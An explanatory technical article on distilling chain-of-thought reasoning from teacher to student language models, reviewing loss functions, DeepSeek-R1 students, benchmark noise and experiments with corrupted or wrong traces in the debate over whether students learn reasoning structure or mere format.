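# Distilling chain-of-thought reasoning from a teacher model: copying format, supervising steps and preserving structure

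## What it means to distil a chain of thought

Chain-of-thought distillation trains one language model on the written reasoning of another. A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Many such models write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before they give a final answer. The text a model writes before its final answer is called its trace. A strong model, the teacher, writes solutions to thousands of problems, and a second, usually much smaller model, the student, trains on them until it produces solutions of the same kind. The main appeal is that a small student costs far less to run than its teacher.

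Few researchers doubt that distilling chains of thought raises the student model's scores, but they disagree about what the student learns from the teacher's traces. Some think copying whole solutions is enough to transfer the structure of the reasoning. Others think it transfers little more than the format.

### The imitation loss

The basic method is supervised fine-tuning, or imitation: the student, already a working language model, trains further by predicting the teacher's text token by token. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, write the loss, the quantity that training pushes down, in its standard form:

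$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

Here x is the problem and y = (y₁, …, y_N) is the teacher's solution, which is N tokens long and includes both the trace and the final answer. The token at position i is y_i, and y_{<i} is all the tokens before it. The student's adjustable parameters are θ, and p_θ(y_i | x, y_{<i}) is the probability the student assigns to the teacher's next token, given the problem and the teacher's text so far. Training averages this sum over the training set. A token adds nothing to the sum if the student already gives it probability 1, 0.69 if the probability is 0.5, and 4.6 if it is 0.01.

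This sum weights every token equally, whether it is a digit in a calculation, the word "wait" or a comma. No term measures whether a step is true or follows from the step before. *HEAL* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) splits the sum into one part for the reasoning and one for the response. When the reasoning runs to thousands of tokens and the answer to a handful, the reasoning accounts for nearly all of the loss. During training, the student always continues from the teacher's earlier tokens, but at test time it has to continue from its own text, including any mistakes.

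Older forms of distillation matched the teacher's full probability distribution over possible next tokens, which carries more information than one sampled text. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) gives two reasons why work on reasoning mostly uses only the text: companies often withhold their models' probabilities, and different model families split text into different tokens, so their distributions do not line up. Some recent work changes the loss instead, replacing −log p with −p, where p is the probability the student gives to the teacher's token. The gradient of −log p with respect to p has size 1/p, so it is a hundred times larger for a token at probability 0.01 than for one near 1, while the gradient of −p is the same size for every token. Yu and colleagues found that −p does better on simple traces but loses its advantage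 as traces grow longer and more complex, where −log p keeps improving.

### From short traces to DeepSeek-R1

The early experiments used traces of a few sentences each. In *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers*, Ho, Schmid and Yun (2022) prompted the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 to think step by step, threw out the solutions with wrong final answers and fine-tuned students of 0.3 to 6.7 billion parameters on the rest. Their largest student solved 33% of MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, against 5% when they only prompted the same model to reason. With up to 64 different traces for each training problem, it reached 53%. *Teaching Small Language Models to Reason* (2022) reported a similar gain on the grade-school problems of GSM8K, where an 11-billion-parameter student rose from 8.11% to 21.99% after training on traces from the 540-billion-parameter PaLM. In *SCOTT* (2023),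 the student wrote its reasoning before its answer, because reasoning that comes after the answer cannot influence it.

Rejection sampling, which remains standard practice, means sampling several traces per problem from the teacher and keeping those whose final answer matches the key. No one has to read the traces, but some that are kept may contain flawed reasoning. As Ho and colleagues pointed out, a correct answer does not guarantee correct reasoning, especially on multiple-choice questions. Rejection sampling also removes the problems that the teacher cannot solve. When Zhang and colleagues drew 64 attempts per problem from the teacher Qwen3-32B on a 2025 competition set, about 13% of the hard problems yielded no correct trace.

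*Teaching Small Language Models to Reason* recommended one remedy, showing the teacher the answer in advance, but later evidence on harder problems suggests that this hurts distillation. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) tested it on the 262 hardest problems in the MATH-500 test set. Training on traces that the teacher wrote without the answer gave a score of 92.6, compared with 72.5 for traces written with the answer in view. When the teacher had the answer, it tended to state it earlier in the trace. Zhang and colleagues therefore give a hint only near the point where the teacher's uncertainty rises sharply, and then filter out traces that skip to the known answer.

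The scale of distillation changed in January 2025, when the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek-AI published *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It had trained its model largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries problems and training strengthens whatever earned a reward, mainly for a correct final answer. The resulting traces often ran to thousands of tokens, with checks, false starts and changes of approach. DeepSeek-AI then assembled 804,745 samples, roughly 600,000 on reasoning tasks and 200,000 on other tasks such as writing and translation. The mathematical samples averaged about 6,100 tokens. For the reasoning samples, it kept only correct responses and dropped traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code, so the filter selected for format as well as correctness.

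DeepSeek-AI fine-tuned six open models on this set by imitation alone, making two to three passes over the data. Four were Qwen models (1.5 to 32 billion parameters) and two were Llama models (8 and 70 billion). To test whether a small model could do as well without a teacher, DeepSeek-AI also trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. That model solved 47.0% of the problems in the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, compared with 72.6% for the distilled student of the same size.

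### One small problem, five traces

A simple arithmetic problem shows what a student model might be copying. Three boxes hold 12 pens each. Their owner gives away 6 pens and shares the rest equally among 5 people. How many pens does each person get?

| Version | Trace | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Okay, three boxes of 12 make 36 pens. Giving 6 away leaves 30. Wait, let me check: 30 + 6 = 36, good. So 30 ÷ 5 gives 6 each. | 6 |
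| Wrong number | Okay, three boxes of 12 make 38 pens. Giving 6 away leaves 32. Wait, let me check: 32 + 6 = 38, good. So 32 ÷ 5 gives 6.4 each. | 6.4 |
| Shuffled steps | So 30 ÷ 5 gives 6 each. Wait, let me check: 30 + 6 = 36, good. Okay, three boxes of 12 make 36 pens. Giving 6 away leaves 30. | 6 |
| Stock words removed | Three boxes of 12 make 36 pens. Giving 6 away leaves 30. 30 + 6 = 36. 30 ÷ 5 gives 6 each. | 6 |
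| Format only | Okay, let me think about the boxes. There are some pens to consider. Wait, let me check that: yes, good. So that settles it. | 6 |

Content means the facts, numbers and calculations inside individual steps. The wrong-number version changes only the content, so the same steps come in the same order and each still builds on the one before. Structure means which steps occur, in what order, and which depend on which. Shuffling destroys the order but leaves every sentence true. Format means the surface of the trace, including its tags, layout, length and stock phrases such as "wait" or "let me check". The last version keeps this format but doesn't compute anything.

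These versions follow experiments that Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) ran on real traces in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*. The way an error enters a trace affects how to read any result of this kind. In the pens trace, the wrong 38 carries forward, as a teacher's own slip would, and the later steps remain consistent with it. Li and colleagues also replaced digits at random throughout a trace, which could turn 36 into 71 in one sentence and 94 in the next. A reader could then no longer see from the numbers that one step feeds another, so heavy corruption of content also damages structure.

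Li and colleagues class stock words such as "wait" as content, but they fit better with format, because deleting "wait" from the pens trace removes no fact or calculation. An edit to format can easily remove a step too. Deleting the whole sentence that contains "wait" would also have deleted the check 30 + 6 = 36. Yu and colleagues draw a broader division between "factual knowledge", which covers the problem's constraints and the execution of calculations, and "reasoning behaviors", such as breaking a problem down and sustaining a long derivation. Their factual knowledge is close to content as defined above, and their reasoning behaviours include most of structure, though the category doesn't distinguish between kinds of structure.

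### What researchers mean by "structure"

As early as 2022, Ho and colleagues wrote that the main signal for the student was the structure of the teacher's output rather than the specific text. They did not define "structure", and later papers have used the word in at least four senses.

The simplest structure is the order of steps, which is what shuffling tests. A dependency graph holds more information. Each step is a point, and an arrow runs from it to any step that uses its result. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) has a workable rule for drawing the arrows, which is that a step depends on an earlier one if it takes that step's conclusion as a premise. In the pens trace, the calculation of 30 uses 36 and the calculation of 6 uses 30, so the three calculations make sense in only one order. If the problem mentioned two aunts and three cousins instead of 5 people, the solver would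 also have to add 2 and 3, and could do so before or after counting the pens. The graph would be the same either way. *LLMs Think with DAGs* (2026) generalizes this by treating a written trace as one projection of an underlying graph that several texts can share.

Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought*, built such graphs for long traces. Two-thirds of the models that produced the traces were students from the DeepSeek-R1 release. They split each trace at words like "therefore" and "however", and had a language model label the link between each pair of steps as inference, background knowledge, observation, reflection on the reasoning, repetition or none. They then merged steps that repeat each other, so the graph can loop back where the trace returns to an earlier result. A second network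 predicted from the graph alone whether the final answer was right. It scored 70.5% for the 7-billion-parameter student and 65.4% for the 14-billion one, against 65.9% and 57.6% for a simple baseline built on length. These gains are modest, and they show only a correlation between the graph's structure and correctness. Stronger evidence that the graph separates structure from content is that a network of the same general kind identified 66.5% of the redundant steps but only 7.9% of the steps with invented or false content.

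A third usage refers to the pattern of checking and backtracking, meaning whether a trace verifies its results, abandons a failing approach and returns to an earlier point. Li and colleagues include this in what they call global structure. The pattern is hard to measure directly, so researchers often count words instead. *DeepSeek-R1* tracks ten reflective words, among them "wait", "mistake" and "check", whose frequency rose five- to sevenfold during the reinforcement learning of a precursor model. Such a count uses format as a proxy for structure, so the empty pens trace scores as well as the original.

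Finally, structure can mean the choice among possible sub-problems. A solver could start the pens problem with 3 × 12, but it could also take the 6 pens from one box and add 12 + 12 + 6, or divide by 5 first (36 ÷ 5 = 7.2 and 6 ÷ 5 = 1.2) and then subtract. *ThoughtProbe* (2025) describes how sampling different continuations at each step turns a single chain into a tree. Structure in this sense is how often the teacher takes each branch, so a single trace doesn't reveal it. With one solution per problem, the student is trained on only one path through the tree.

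### The tests and their noise

Most of the experiments report the same few benchmarks. AIME 2024 consists of the 30 problems from that year's American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high-school students. MATH-500 is a selection of 500 competition problems of varied difficulty. GPQA-Diamond contains expert-written questions in biology, chemistry and physics, and often serves to check whether training on mathematics carries over to something else. *DeepSeek-R1* gives these scores, in per cent, for the teacher and its six students:

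| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B student | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |
| Qwen 7B student | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Llama 8B student | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 |
| Qwen 14B student | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Qwen 32B student | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Llama 70B student | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 |

Frontier models have since largely saturated the mathematics tests, and the teacher was already scoring near the maximum on MATH-500 in January 2025. The tests are still somewhat useful for small students, whose scores on AIME 2024 range from 28.9 to 72.6.

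AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points, and a fall from 40.0 to 36.7 means solving eleven problems instead of twelve. If a student's true rate is 40%, the standard error of a single run is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 30), about 9 points, and the standard error of the difference between two such students is about 13 points. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of chance by running nine models 20 times each with different random seeds. Scores on small tests varied with a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points. They advise averaging at least ten runs, and DeepSeek-AI averaged 64 for AIME. Five may not be enough, since *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) warns that two separate sets of five runs can disagree on the 30 problems of AIME 2025.

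Averaging over repeated runs reduces the noise from any single run, but scores still depend on which 30 problems the examiners set and on differences in set-up. When Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek student on different computing clusters, its AIME 2024 score shifted by up to 6 points. MATH-500 is much steadier, with a standard error of about 1.3 points at a score of 90%, but five of the six students above score between 89.1 and 94.5, which leaves little room to detect gains from a better training method.

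## The view that copying whole solutions already transfers structure

The imitation loss contains no term for structure, but it is sensitive to structure all the same. By the chain rule of probability, the student's probabilities for the successive tokens multiply to its probability for the whole text:

$$\prod_{i=1}^{N} p_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) = p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The loss is therefore the negative logarithm of the probability of the complete solution. The same sentences in another order would have a different probability. Given unlimited data and capacity, a student that minimized this loss would reproduce the teacher's distribution of traces, including the order of the steps, their dependencies, the backtracking and how often the teacher takes each branch. Actual students train on a few thousand to about a million traces, and only experiments can show how much of this structure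 they learn. Researchers who favour plain imitation argue that students learn a great deal of it, and that the content of the traces hardly needs to be correct.

### Seventeen thousand traces

In early 2025, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model that normally writes short solutions, on 17,000 DeepSeek-R1 traces for mathematics and coding problems. Its score rose from 16.7 to 56.7 on AIME 2024 and from 84.8 to 90.8 on MATH-500. OpenAI's o1-preview, then a leading commercial reasoning model, scored 44.6 on the same AIME problems. DeepSeek-AI's own student of this size scored 72.6, but it had trained on 47 times as many samples.

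Trace length mattered a great deal. When Li and colleagues also trained the student on short solutions from a public collection, its scores fell on all four mathematics tests, including a drop from 84.8 to 70.4 on MATH-500. After training on about 4,600 long traces, a student wrote nearly 16,000 tokens per AIME problem, up from about 800, and much less on easier problems.

Full fine-tuning, which adjusts every parameter, turned out to be unnecessary. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each weight matrix W and trains only a small correction, the product BA of two thin matrices. For a 5,000 × 5,000 matrix and a correction of rank 64, this means training 640,000 numbers instead of 25 million. With 7,000 traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, another open reasoning model, the LoRA student scored 40.0 on AIME 2024 and 86.6 on MATH-500, compared with 33.3 and 87.8 for full fine-tuning. Earlier work had found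 that LoRA performs much worse than full fine-tuning when a model has to absorb new knowledge. From this contrast, Li and colleagues inferred that long reasoning depends less on new knowledge than on learning structured patterns.

Another of their comparisons supports the same conclusion. They let several untrained students answer each problem many times and used an answer key to pick the best attempt. Between 2 and 16 attempts were enough to match a single attempt by the same model after training. The students evidently had much of the ability before training, and those that had little of it gained little. Trained on the same traces, Llama-3.1-8B improved only from an average of 2.3 to 12.3, while Qwen2.5-14B improved from 34.1 to 63.1.

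### Damaging the traces on purpose

Li and colleagues tested which part of a trace the student needs by training the 32-billion-parameter student on 4,618 correct QwQ traces and on several altered copies of that set. They used "structure" to mean which steps occur and in what order, including checks and changes of approach. They had a language model split each trace at every check, backtrack or other change of direction, so one step could contain many calculations. They then shuffled the steps, deleted them, or replaced them with steps from correct traces for other problems, a change they call insertion. They left the worked solution that follows each trace unchanged in every version.

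For content, they replaced digits at random, removed stock words such as "wait" and "alternatively", or used an equal number of traces that had reached a wrong answer. The averages cover MATH-500, AIME 2024, the 40 problems of an easier competition called AMC 2023, and OlympiadBench:

| Training traces | Average score | Change from untrained | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained student) | 56.7 | – | 84.8 |
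| Correct, intact | 66.3 | +9.6 | 89.2 |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1 | +6.4 | 88.6 |
| 70% of digits corrupted | 62.0 | +5.3 | 85.6 |
| All digits corrupted | 2.7 | −54.0 | 5.4 |
| All stock words removed | 63.0 | +6.3 | 86.6 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 | −0.6 | 81.8 |
| All steps deleted | 49.5 | −7.2 | 79.2 |
| All steps inserted from other problems | 44.5 | −12.2 | 77.0 |

The students' responses closely copied their training traces. After a student trained on fully shuffled traces, over 92% of its responses opened with a word like "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider. Students trained on traces with inserted steps announced a "Case 2" without a "Case 1". This is good evidence that imitation transfers the order of steps, even when the order is bad. The student trained on shuffled traces scored poorly even though it used more reflective words and wrote about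 18,000 tokens per AIME problem, compared with 13,000 for the student trained on intact traces.

### How much the damage proves

Li and colleagues concluded that structure is critical while the content of individual steps has minimal impact. Their claim about structure is better supported than their claim about content. They describe the student trained on traces with 70% of the digits corrupted as only 4.3 points below the one trained on intact traces, but training on intact traces added only 9.6 points in total, so the corruption removed almost half of the benefit. Wrong answers and missing stock words each removed about a third.

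The amounts of damage are also hard to compare, because corrupted digits and displaced steps have no common unit, and the ranking depends on which amounts are compared. With a third of the steps affected, the averages were 62.3 for shuffling, 62.3 for deletion and 63.7 for insertion, about the same as the 62.0 to 64.5 for corrupting between 20% and 70% of the digits. At around two-thirds, structural damage was clearly worse (52.0 to 57.2). At 100%, however, corrupting the digits was far more harmful than anything done to the steps. Content therefore matters a great deal once the share of corrupted digits passes some point between 70% and 100%.

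A short calculation suggests why that point comes so late. Suppose a random digit replaces each original digit with probability c, and that the student could otherwise work out the right one. Since a random digit is right one time in ten, the best prediction the student can learn gives the right digit a probability of (1 − c) + c/10. At c = 0.7 this is 0.37, compared with 0.07 for each wrong digit, so the right digit is still about five times as likely as any other. At c = 1 all ten digits are equally likely, and the student learns to write numbers at random. This is idealized, because corrupted digits earlier in the trace also make the right one harder to work out. But it suggests that a student can tolerate 70% corruption because the remaining signal is strong enough to learn from, not because the content is unimportant.

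Shuffling also fails to isolate the effect of order, because it separates steps from the results they use. In the shuffled pens trace, the student has to predict "30 ÷ 5" before the 30 has been calculated, so it is trained to state numbers it has not derived. A cleaner experiment would swap only steps that don't depend on each other. Deletion removes content along with structure and shortens the traces, and insertion adds irrelevant content. The experiments show that students need coherent traces, but not whether the benefit comes from order, dependency or the pattern of checking.

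Some of these differences may be due to chance, because Li and colleagues trained each model only once. If the tests are independent, a single pass over them gives the average score a standard error of about 3 points, nearly all of it from AIME and AMC. Removing 20%, 50% and 100% of the stock words gave scores of 62.3, 65.9 and 63.0, which looks like noise. The small differences among the content edits therefore mean little. The large structural effects are less likely to be chance. They also appear on MATH-500, where scores are less noisy and full shuffling, deletion and insertion all left the student below its untrained score.

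The published version of Li, Cao and colleagues' *Language Models Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (*Findings of EMNLP*, November 2025) makes the claim more cautiously. It drops the original subtitle, "Structure, not content, is what matters!" A section heading now calls structure "a key" to learning instead of "the key", and the abstract ties the finding to "data-efficient fine-tuning". Where the abstract once described the impact of content as minimal, it now says that training on wrong content still brings significant gains, while wrong structure brings smaller gains or losses. A graph that stops at about 70% modification replaces the full table of damaged traces, so the collapse to 2.7 no longer appears. A new limitations section adds that the conclusions, mostly from 7,000 and 17,000 traces, may not hold for distillation on DeepSeek-AI's scale.

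### Training only on wrong answers

A teacher's own wrong answers make a more natural test than random digits. Yu and colleagues had Qwen3-4B answer 3,000 competition problems 16 times each, with its long "thinking" mode switched off. They sorted the traces by final answer into 22,222 correct and 25,778 wrong ones, and trained separate students on each group. Averaged over four students, five mathematics tests and two loss functions, students trained on wrong answers reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on correct answers. The students had some of that accuracy before training, so it is fairer to compare how much they improved. Training on wrong answers produced 94.7% of the improvement that training on correct answers did. Yu and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each test problem, so these results are much less noisy than the ones from damaged traces.

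The result also held outside mathematics. On tests of general knowledge, science and coding, the two groups of students differed by about one point on average. Results were similar when students trained on science questions or on traces that Qwen3-4B wrote in thinking mode, although with the Qwen3-4B traces the larger student lost 2 points (46.5 against 44.4).

An example from Yu and colleagues shows how a wrong answer can follow mostly sound steps. The problem is to compute 8/4 · 12/8 · 16/12 · … · 2008/2004. Each numerator cancels with the next denominator, leaving 2008/4 = 502. In one wrong trace, the teacher found the right general term, (k+1)/k, but ran k from 2 to 502 instead of from 1 to 501. It then cancelled the terms correctly and got 503/2. Rejection sampling would discard this trace for one indexing error, just as it would discard the pens trace with 38 in place of 36. Yu and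 colleagues acknowledge that their wrong set contains many such "near-correct" traces, because a competent teacher wrote them. Their result shows that students tolerate local slips, but it is much weaker evidence about traces whose reasoning has broken down.

The wrong traces also come disproportionately from hard problems, because a teacher gets those wrong more often, and the wrong set was 16% larger. Both differences could offset some of the harm from errors. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten et al., 2025) found that students learn more from questions that a language model rates as difficult or answers at length than from randomly selected ones.

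Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Mistakes*, used equally large sets of correct and wrong traces. The teacher was Qwen3-8B, and the five students had between 3 and 32 billion parameters. After training on mathematics, the students given correct traces scored between 4.5 points higher and 2.1 points lower on mathematics tests than those given wrong traces. The students given wrong traces did better on every test of other subjects, sometimes by more than 10 points. Tian and colleagues also classified the errors, which helps address the objection about near-correct traces. In a second training set, built from multiple-choice questions in the general-knowledge test MMLU, they attributed 4,116 of 8,697 wrong traces to faulty logic. Wrong traces from this set still raised the 7-billion-parameter student's general reasoning score from 44.5 to 62.2, close to the 65.0 it reached with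 correct ones. Some flawed logic seems tolerable, at least when the student only has to choose among options.

The same pattern appears in much larger projects. Guha and colleagues ran more than 1,000 experiments on how to assemble training data, most of them with 31,600 traces and a 7-billion-parameter student. Keeping only traces whose mathematical answers a language model had verified gave an average score of 40.0 over eight tests, while keeping the same number at random gave 41.6. They dropped the filtering and trained the final student on 1.2 million traces by imitation alone. It scored 53.3 on AIME 2025, against 38.0 for DeepSeek-AI's student of the same size. It was also the best model of its size with public training data, even when compared with models that had used reinforcement learning. This partly answers the worry that imitation looks good only on small datasets. *Stepwise-Querying*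 (2026) also reports that unfiltered traces produced better students than correct traces alone.

A correct answer is neither necessary nor sufficient for a trace to teach well, as the MATH-500 results for traces written with the answer in view showed. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* found the same harm in coding, even though every program in the training set passed its tests. There was no penalty on multiple-choice questions, where the student selects an answer instead of deriving one. The steps in these traces justify an answer that was already known, so the defect lies in how they lead to it. This is further evidence that structure matters, and it doesn't depend on cutting up or shuffling traces.

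### Fewer problems, and easier ones

If students mainly needed facts and solution methods, they should benefit from seeing many different problems. Yu and colleagues tested this by holding the number of sampled traces at about 64,000 and varying the number of problems, from 500 problems with 128 attempts each to 16,000 problems with 4 attempts each. They kept only the correct traces. The average scores on mathematics were almost the same:

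| Student | 500 problems × 128 | 16,000 problems × 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 28.0 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 43.8 | 43.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.9 | 39.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 29.1 | 28.8 |

A student trained on 128 attempts at one problem is exposed to many of the teacher's approaches, so variety among solutions may substitute for variety among problems. Guha and colleagues found a similar trade-off in their science data, where sampling up to 16 answers per question did about as well as using more questions with one answer each.

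Yu and colleagues then removed most of what the student could learn about particular answers by selecting problems it had already solved in at least 7 of 8 attempts. This left 444 problems for Qwen3-8B-Base and 643 for Qwen3-14B-Base, and they sampled enough traces to match the size of their earlier experiments. Training on these easy problems improved the students almost as much as training on 3,000 random ones. The students can't have gained much from the answers, though the traces may still have shown them new methods or facts.

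They also tested students on the same problems whose wrong solutions the students had trained on. Memorizing those solutions should have lowered a student's score, but Qwen3-4B-Base rose from 13.1% to 34.6%, nearly the 36.4% it reached when trained on correct traces. The training set averaged more than eight wrong traces per problem, and these need not share the same wrong answer, so the student had little chance to memorize one.

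Yu and colleagues derive the Behavioral Hypothesis from these results: distillation mainly teaches a student to organize what it already knows into sustained, step-by-step reasoning, and memorizing correct and varied facts contributes less. Their "reasoning behaviors" include more than the order of steps, which Li and colleagues disturbed, and Yu and colleagues ran no experiment that separates one behavior from another.

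Their scores for repeated attempts fit the hypothesis. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base solved 19.1% of the test problems on an average attempt, but 62.8% at least once in 16 attempts. Training on correct traces raised the first figure to 42.8% and the second only to 69.6%. Most of the gain came from the student reliably solving problems it could already solve occasionally. One would also expect this if the student had learned little more than a style of answering, which is how critics of imitation interpret such results.

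Much of this evidence comes from closely related teachers and students. QwQ and the student in the damaged-trace experiments are both Qwen models, as are Tian and colleagues' teacher and four of their five students. In Yu and colleagues' main experiment, the teacher, Qwen3-4B, is the post-trained version of one of its students, Qwen3-4B-Base. Errors in a related teacher's traces may do a student little harm because the rest of each trace resembles the student's own output, and *Shape of Thought* (2025) attributes the value of flawed traces largely to this similarity.

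Yu and colleagues ran two checks on whether tolerance of errors depends on the teacher and student sharing a model family. With Google's Gemma3-12B as the teacher, Qwen students did equally well when trained on correct and wrong traces (38.5 and 38.4 for the 4-billion-parameter student). With the usual Qwen teacher and the standard loss, correct traces raised a Llama student's score from 17.5 to 29.2, and wrong ones raised it to 26.7. Wrong traces thus gave the Llama student 79% of the improvement that correct ones did, compared with 94% or more for the Qwen students. Tolerance of errors doesn't require a shared family, but it may be greater when the teacher and student share one.

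### Which loss learns a long trace

If students learn structure by copying, the loss should matter, because it determines which tokens they copy most carefully. Yu and colleagues compared the standard −log p with the simpler −p on three sets of traces. The short ones, averaging 426 tokens, came from a public collection of worked solutions. Qwen3-4B wrote the medium ones (1,337 tokens) without its thinking mode and the long ones (9,062 tokens) with it. In each cell of the table, the average score on mathematics under −log p comes first and the score under −p second:

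| Student | Short traces | Medium traces | Long traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 22.8 / 37.4 | 42.8 / 44.1 | 45.6 / 40.5 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 29.3 / 43.0 | 47.5 / 48.4 | 56.1 / 48.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.9 / 33.9 | 39.2 / 39.6 | 46.4 / 17.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.3 / 21.8 | 29.2 / 29.6 | 30.3 / 23.3 |

All four students do better with −p on short traces and with −log p on long ones. Yu and colleagues explain this by the factor of 1/p that separates the two gradients. The effect of this factor is easier to see at z, the raw score that the student computes for the teacher's token before turning scores into probabilities. Raising z changes p at the rate p(1 − p), so training pushes z up with a strength of 1 − p under −log p, the standard loss, and p(1 − p) under −p. These strengths are 0.99 and about 0.01 for a token the student gives a probability of 0.01, 0.5 and 0.25 for a token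 at 0.5, and both about 0.01 for a token at 0.99. The standard loss therefore pushes hardest on the tokens the student gives the lowest probability, while −p has almost no effect on those and pushes hardest on tokens with a probability near 0.5.

Whether −p helps depends on what the surprising tokens are. Yu and colleagues argue that in short, predictable solutions these tokens are mostly noise, such as an odd choice of words, and the standard loss wastes training on fitting them. In long traces, many of them mark the points where the reasoning turns back or tries something else, so a student that never learns them misses the transitions that connect the parts of the trace. On their account, ordinary imitation is already well suited to learning structure from long traces, and −p is popular because it was tested on short ones.

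The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length, because the short traces also came from a different source and students made one pass over them instead of the usual three. The −p loss may also have an advantage on short traces simply because it ignores surprising tokens and so changes the student's behavior less. Li and colleagues had found that imitating short solutions makes a capable student worse.

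Yu and colleagues also infer the role of the turning points without measuring the loss on them. In support, they note that after training on long traces, Qwen2.5-7B generated about 29,000 tokens per problem with −p and 14,000 with −log p, as though it had not learned when to stop with −p. Llama-3.1-8B showed a similar pattern. But Qwen3-4B-Base generated fewer tokens with −p, about 6,000 against 12,000 with −log p, and its accuracy also fell with −p. The gradient argument explains why −p gives little weight to surprising tokens, but failure to stop can't be the only reason the scores fall.

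## The view that copying transfers format and little else

Critics of imitation accept that students trained on whole solutions score higher, but doubt that this reflects better reasoning, because a student that already has most of the ability may only need to learn what a solution looks like. This criticism predates long reasoning traces. Gudibande and colleagues found in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) that open models trained on ChatGPT's answers copied its style but gained little of its ability.

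### Ten worked solutions

In *The Emperor's New Reasoning*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a student model on only ten solutions, making 20 passes over them. The student was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model, which has been pre-trained but not tuned as an assistant. The teacher was the assistant version of the same model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which writes concise step-by-step solutions with the final answer in a box. For each benchmark, the ten problems came from a matching part of BigMath, a public collection.

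Training on ten solutions raised the student's score on MATH-500 from 54.2 to 81.2. rStar-Math, a far more elaborate method that combines tree search with a model that scores individual steps, had reached 78.4, according to its developers. Yang and colleagues give the two gains as 49.8% and 44.6% relative to the starting score, or 27.0 and 24.2 points. Training on ten solutions also beat rStar-Math on problems from China's college entrance examination but fell short on the other three benchmarks. Its average over all five was 64.0, compared with 66.7 for rStar-Math.

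Yang and colleagues then damaged the ten examples in various ways:

| Ten training examples | Average of five tests | Share of the gain kept | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained student) | 37.8 | – | 54.2 |
| Correct solutions | 64.0 | 100% | 81.2 |
| Incorrect answers | 62.6 | 94% | 79.2 |
| Steps out of order | 52.4 | 56% | 69.8 |
| Garbled characters | 51.6 | 53% | 64.4 |
| Mismatched solutions | 46.7 | 34% | 48.4 |
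| Final answers only | 8.3 | none | 16.8 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that the student mimics the look of step-by-step reasoning without learning the reasoning itself. The result for incorrect answers fits that conclusion, but the other results fit it less well. The mismatched examples still look like solutions, with well-formed steps that don't fit the final answer, yet two-thirds of the gain disappears and the student does worse on MATH-500 than with no training. They also use "format" for the whole step-by-step procedure, including the order of the steps. Disordering the steps, which is a loss of structure in the simplest sense, removes nearly half the gain.

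As a robustness check, Yang and colleagues trained on five fresh draws of ten examples. The scores on MATH-500 averaged 81.0 with a standard deviation of 0.6, so the choice of examples hardly matters. When they put two worked examples in the prompt instead of training on ten, the score fell on four of the five tests. In that comparison, however, the untrained model scored 37.5 on a set of college mathematics problems, against 21.6 in the main experiment, which raises questions about the baseline. They don't explain the difference or discuss the prompt template they used.

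They also found that more data did not help. The student averaged 65.3 over four tests with ten examples per benchmark and 64.2 with 2,500, which they interpret as a sign that learning a format saturates quickly. But the teacher itself averaged only 66.8 on these tests, so after ten examples the student had little left to gain by copying it.

The effect was also much weaker outside the Qwen family. The same ten solutions raised the average score on six tests from 34.5 to 57.3 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and from 46.6 to 56.2 for Qwen2.5-14B, but only from 3.6 to 11.2 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 9.9 to 10.2 for DeepSeek-Math-7B. The assistant versions of the last two models average 38.9 and 37.8, so ordinary post-training improves them far more than ten well-formatted solutions do. The result also doesn't extend to long traces, since ten traces from DeepSeek-R1 lowered Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average from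 34.5 to 31.2.

### DeepSeek-R1's style from a weaker teacher

Long traces are the more important case. In *Style over Substance*, Lippmann and Yang (2025) tried to reproduce their style without using the model it came from. They first analyzed 16,710 successful DeepSeek-R1 traces using four stages from the psychology of problem solving: framing the problem, exploring approaches, verifying results and drawing them together. They then searched for "pivots", stock phrases that mark a move between stages, and sorted them into four types: realization ("Wait"), verification ("Let me check"), exploration ("What if") and integration ("Now I see how"). The average trace had about 93 pivots, and 96% of traces had at least three of the four types.

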